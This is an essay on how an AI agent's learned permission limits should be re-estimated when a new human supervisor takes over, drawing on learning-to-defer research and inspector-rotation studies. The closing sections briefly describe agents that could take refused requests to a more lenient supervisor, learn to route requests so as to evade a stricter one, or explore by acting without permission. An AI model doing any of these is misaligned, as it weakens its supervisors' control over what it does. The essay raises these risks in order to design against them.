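At s = 1, the log-odds of a denial are −1 + 1 = 0, so the expected number of denials is 5, and 6 − 5 = 1. The most probable severity is therefore 1.0. Its approximate standard deviation is:

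1 / √(10 × 0.25 + 1) = 0.53

Each anchor contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the sum under the root, and the prior contributes 1, so Cho's ten answers together count two and a half times as much as the organisation's prior assumptions about her. The first few answers from a new person are especially valuable, as Wu and colleagues found with their permission assistant.

The table shows what the agent could conclude from other results. To be cautious, the agent calculates denial rates at a severity that the supervisor has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

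| Anchor installs denied (of 10) | Most probable severity | Standard deviation | Cautious denial rate, documentation edits | Cautious denial rate, installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1 | 0.71 | 5% | 28% |
| 3 | +0.1 | 0.57 | 12% | 51% |
| 6 (Cho) | +1.0 | 0.53 | 25% | 71% |
| 9 | +1.9 | 0.57 | 46% | 86% |

Under the 15% rule, a supervisor who denied three anchors or none could let the agent edit documentation without asking from the first day. Cho's agent should ask about everything for now. No result from ten anchors would justify letting an agent install packages without asking, because even a supervisor who approved all ten might refuse 28% of installs.

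If Cho's severity really is +1, she would refuse 12% of documentation edits, which is under the threshold. Showing this with the same caution would take about 150 anchor installs. It would be far quicker to ask her whether the agent may edit documentation on its own.

Cho's severity matters less if the organisation lets supervisors be stricter than its reference severity but not more lenient. With a reference of 0, no supervisor's agent would install packages without asking, and the anchors would only be needed to determine whether Cho wants tighter limits than the standard ones. Given their results, the probability that she does is about 97%.

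These figures assume that the task risks are known and that Cho resembles the existing supervisors. If she comes from a bank where everyone is much stricter, the prior will make her look more lenient than she is until she has answered more questions.

### Systems that meet an expert for the first time

Researchers have studied a related problem under the name *learning to defer*. The system answers some cases itself and passes others to a human expert, according to this rule:

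defer if P(expert is right) ≥ P(system's best answer is right)

Early systems learned the expert's strengths during training, so a hospital would have needed a new system whenever another doctor came on duty. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) trained a system on many experts so that it could adapt to a new one. The new expert first answers a small *context set* of cases with known answers. Tailor and colleagues used 50 cases each for photographs of objects and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. They suggest that a radiologist could do a few "warm-up" diagnoses on old images before a shift, much as Cho judges anchors before taking over.

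For each past case, a neural network converts the case, its right answer and the expert's answer into a list of numbers. It then averages the lists into a description of the expert. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, so an expert who is poor overall but good at recognising cars would still receive pictures of cars.

In a simple simulation with three groups of cases, the system could do no better than guess on one group. It deferred that whole group to an expert who was right 95% of the time and none of it to one who was right 1% of the time. A system built around the average expert deferred the same cases to both. In the image tests, half of the simulated experts in the evaluation were new to the system. Adapting to each expert helped more when their specialities differed more.

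With no context set, the system handled nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues call this safe because the system knows nothing about the expert. But it would be the wrong default for permissions, because an agent that knows nothing about its supervisor has good reason to ask.

Training such a system normally requires many answers from many experts. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduced the number of answers needed by having a model predict each expert's answers to the remaining images. With 100 real answers from each training expert, their best system classified 89.1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and about 82% for the experts alone. A system that treated all experts as one average person reached 85.8%, so most of the improvement over the classifier came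 from consulting experts, and adapting to individual experts added about three percentage points.

The method of adapting to an expert mattered more when the experts were weak. With experts who knew only two of the ten categories, the system designed for an average expert did 11.8 points worse than the classifier alone, and a version fine-tuned on each expert's context set did 12.3 points worse. The two versions that turned the context set into a description of the expert did 0.9 and 3.6 points worse. An agent that assumes its new supervisor is average may therefore do the most damage when that supervisor is far from average.

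The saving applies only to training, and in the tests a new expert still supplied a context set of 50 answers. The experts were simulated, and the method requires each one to be consistently right or consistently wrong about similar cases. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that noise in the small context set can damage the results disproportionately. Ana refuses half of all installs, and with such a method her answers would look like noise unless the agent had recorded what distinguishes the installs she refuses.

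Bayesian methods, which start from a prior as in Cho's case, also address this problem. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes one by Strong and colleagues that builds an explicit, readable estimate of a new expert's performance from a small context set.

### Experts who come, go and change

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate training stage. Its system learns from one case at a time while experts become available, leave and change in ability. After each case, the system learns only whether the answer it used was right. If it consulted one expert, it gets no feedback on what the others would have answered.

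The system sometimes chooses at random among all its options, including answering without consulting anyone, to avoid settling on the wrong expert. In the experiments, it did this half the time for the first 400 cases, 10% of the time by the 10,000th and about 3% by the 100,000th. An agent that explored this way would occasionally choose at random to change a database without permission, so an agent should explore only by asking more often or asking someone else.

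Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the system's average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy. Their upper bound on the gap is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. That rate is reasonable for a stream of 100,000 news articles, one of their tests, but slow for a supervisor who answers 20 requests a day.

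The researchers also tested the system on photographs with added visual noise. They divided real people's labels into three groups, each acting as one expert, and added errors so that the groups had different strengths. The groups stayed fixed and were always available. The system was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a simpler method that consulted a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. The system chose its experts well. One group was right on about 80% of the images it received, although it was right only 44% of the time overall. But the system consulted an expert on about 95% of images, against 55% for the simpler method. When consultations were penalized, the system's average loss was only slightly lower, at 0.395 against 0.413.

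All of these systems need to find out whether an answer was right, and a permission decision seldom reveals that. The organisation needs less information to estimate Cho's severity, because it only has to know how risky other supervisors consider the anchors. But this estimate shows only how strict she is, not whether she recognises danger. To find that out, the organisation needs some anchors with agreed answers, and the methods for unfamiliar experts become relevant for those.

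### What happens when inspectors rotate

A handover can also correct errors, because a new supervisor may notice what the old one had stopped seeing. Evidence from human inspectors supports this.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied whether the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections of medical device plants predicted later product recalls. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years. Poor inspection results did predict recalls, but the prediction became unreliable as an investigator gained experience of a plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the rate of later recalls was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection found.

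Recalls are a better test than the number of violations an inspector reports. Ball told the trade magazine Today's Medical Developments that violations may fall because conditions have improved. A falling denial rate is ambiguous in the same way.

Siemsen suggests that familiarity between managers and a returning investigator lets the plant relax its standards. Ball and colleagues propose never sending the same investigator to a plant twice, or never twice in a row. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, they estimated that full rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year and add $800,000 in travel costs, or about $8,000 per recall avoided.

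The figure for third visits is based on limited data. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. The study also analysed existing records instead of assigning investigators at random, so plants visited repeatedly by the same investigator may have differed from the others in other ways.

A new restaurant inspector may report more violations than the previous one because they are stricter or because they are seeing the restaurant for the first time. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) used inspections in Florida to help separate these effects. After allowing for differences in strictness, they found that a new inspector still reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They attribute this to inspectors paying closer attention on a first visit.

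If supervisors behave similarly, Cho will look stricter in her first weeks than she will be later. An organisation should repeat her anchors after a month or two before treating the first estimate as settled. It should also read her early refusals closely, because she may have noticed dangers that Ben had grown used to.

The comparison with plant inspectors has limits. An inspector visits occasionally and looks for existing faults, while a supervisor may answer dozens of requests a day before the actions run. Plant managers may relax because they know the inspector, but an agent's behaviour changes only if its learned limits or instructions change. An agent's supervisor also needs to understand the project, so frequent rotation could replace an inattentive expert with an attentive person who doesn't know what the commands do. It is safer to get a fresh look by having an outsider review a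 random sample of requests while the usual supervisor stays in charge. If the outsider supervises another agent, the requests they both judge also link the two supervisors' records.

### A handover procedure

The following procedure combines these methods. An organisation would have to test it on its own agents before relying on it.

1. **Freeze learning.** The agent saves its current estimates and stops updating its limits. It continues to record decisions, now under Cho's name. If it kept learning, Cho's refusals would go into the same average as Ben's approvals, and the result would describe neither of them.

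2. **List what the agent may do unasked.** For each permission, the list gives the source, the person who granted it and the date. Permissions inferred from Ben's habits end immediately. Cho confirms or rejects his explicit ones, while company rules and explicit prohibitions stay in force.

3. **Have Cho judge the anchors.** Ten borderline anchors give a rough estimate of her severity. Some should be schema changes, to check that her severity is similar for different kinds of action. The organisation should add planted dangers of the few kinds that could do most harm, along with harmless lookalikes. Cho should answer before she sees how Ben judged the same actions, or she may copy him.

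4. **Run a trial period.** The agent asks about every action whose cautious denial rate is above the threshold. The trial should last for a set number of decisions, because a quiet month may contain very few installs. If Cho judges 40 real installs of the usual risk and refuses 20, her estimated severity stays at 1.0 and its standard deviation falls from 0.53 to 0.27. If Ben is still available, he should independently judge some of the same installs, so that the organisation can compare the two directly.

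5. **Reopen the limits.** The agent calculates new limits at the severity the organisation has chosen and shows Cho the changes in plain language. Once she has confirmed them, it resumes learning from her decisions, with random audits of whatever it now does unasked. The organisation repeats the anchors later to see whether her early strictness has lasted.

A handover from Ana to Ben can follow the same steps, although most changes will loosen the limits. If Ben is only covering while Ana is on holiday, the agent should keep her limits, follow any stricter instructions he gives and leave his decisions out of its estimates for her. A new version of a reviewing model also counts as a new supervisor, but it can judge hundreds of anchors before it starts work.

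### Several supervisors at once

Many agents work for a team, so the supervisor can change from one request to the next. If such an agent doesn't record who answered, it learns an average denial rate. With equal numbers of installs from Ana and Ben, that average is 31%, which is too low for Ana and too high for Ben. The agent needs one set of task risks for everyone and a separate severity for each person. It also needs a record of who is responsible for each project, so that a permission from Ben doesn't apply to Ana's work.

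When two people are responsible for the same action, the rule for combining their answers matters as much as their severity. If Ana and Ben judge independently:

| Rule | Installs refused | Schema changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ben decides alone | 12% | 50% |
| Ana decides alone | 50% | 88% |
| Approval from either is enough | 6% | 44% |
| Both must approve | 56% | 94% |

Letting either supervisor approve a request makes the team more lenient than Ben, its most lenient member, and each added supervisor makes it more lenient. The same thing happens if an agent can take a refused request to another supervisor. A refusal should therefore stand until the person who gave it, or someone with authority over that person, reconsiders. Any second request should mention the refusal.

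Similarly, an agent that could choose whom to ask would send installs to Ben if it learned to avoid delays, because he is more likely to approve them and approvals let it finish tasks sooner. This would happen even if nobody designed the agent to evade Ana.

Research on deferral offers a better criterion. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives each expert a cost for every case:

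cost of asking expert j = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

Here α is the penalty for a wrong answer and β the penalty for consulting that expert, and both can differ between experts. In the earlier signal detection example, Ana refuses 50% of safe actions and 88% of dangerous ones, while Ben refuses 12% and 50%. If half the actions are dangerous, each is wrong 31% of the time, so this formula alone wouldn't distinguish them, even though Ana's errors are mostly refusals of safe actions and Ben's are mostly approvals of dangerous ones.

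Suppose a missed danger is as bad as 20 interruptions, a needless refusal is as bad as 2, and both supervisors' time is equally valuable. Ana is then the better person to ask about kinds of action that are dangerous more than about 9% of the time, and Ben is better for safer kinds. The more discerning colleague from that example, who matches Ben on safe actions and Ana on dangerous ones, would be at least as good as either of them for every kind of action.

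These error rates have to come from planted actions or outcomes, since approvals alone can't show who is right. The rates can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues suggest tracking each expert separately, so that a case can go to whoever is currently most reliable.

If the agent sent every difficult request to the discerning colleague, that person would tire and the agent would again be learning from a single supervisor. The organisation can avoid this by limiting how many requests each person receives and assigning a small share at random. The organisation should also set the routing rule, because an agent that chooses its supervisor has some control over its own limits.
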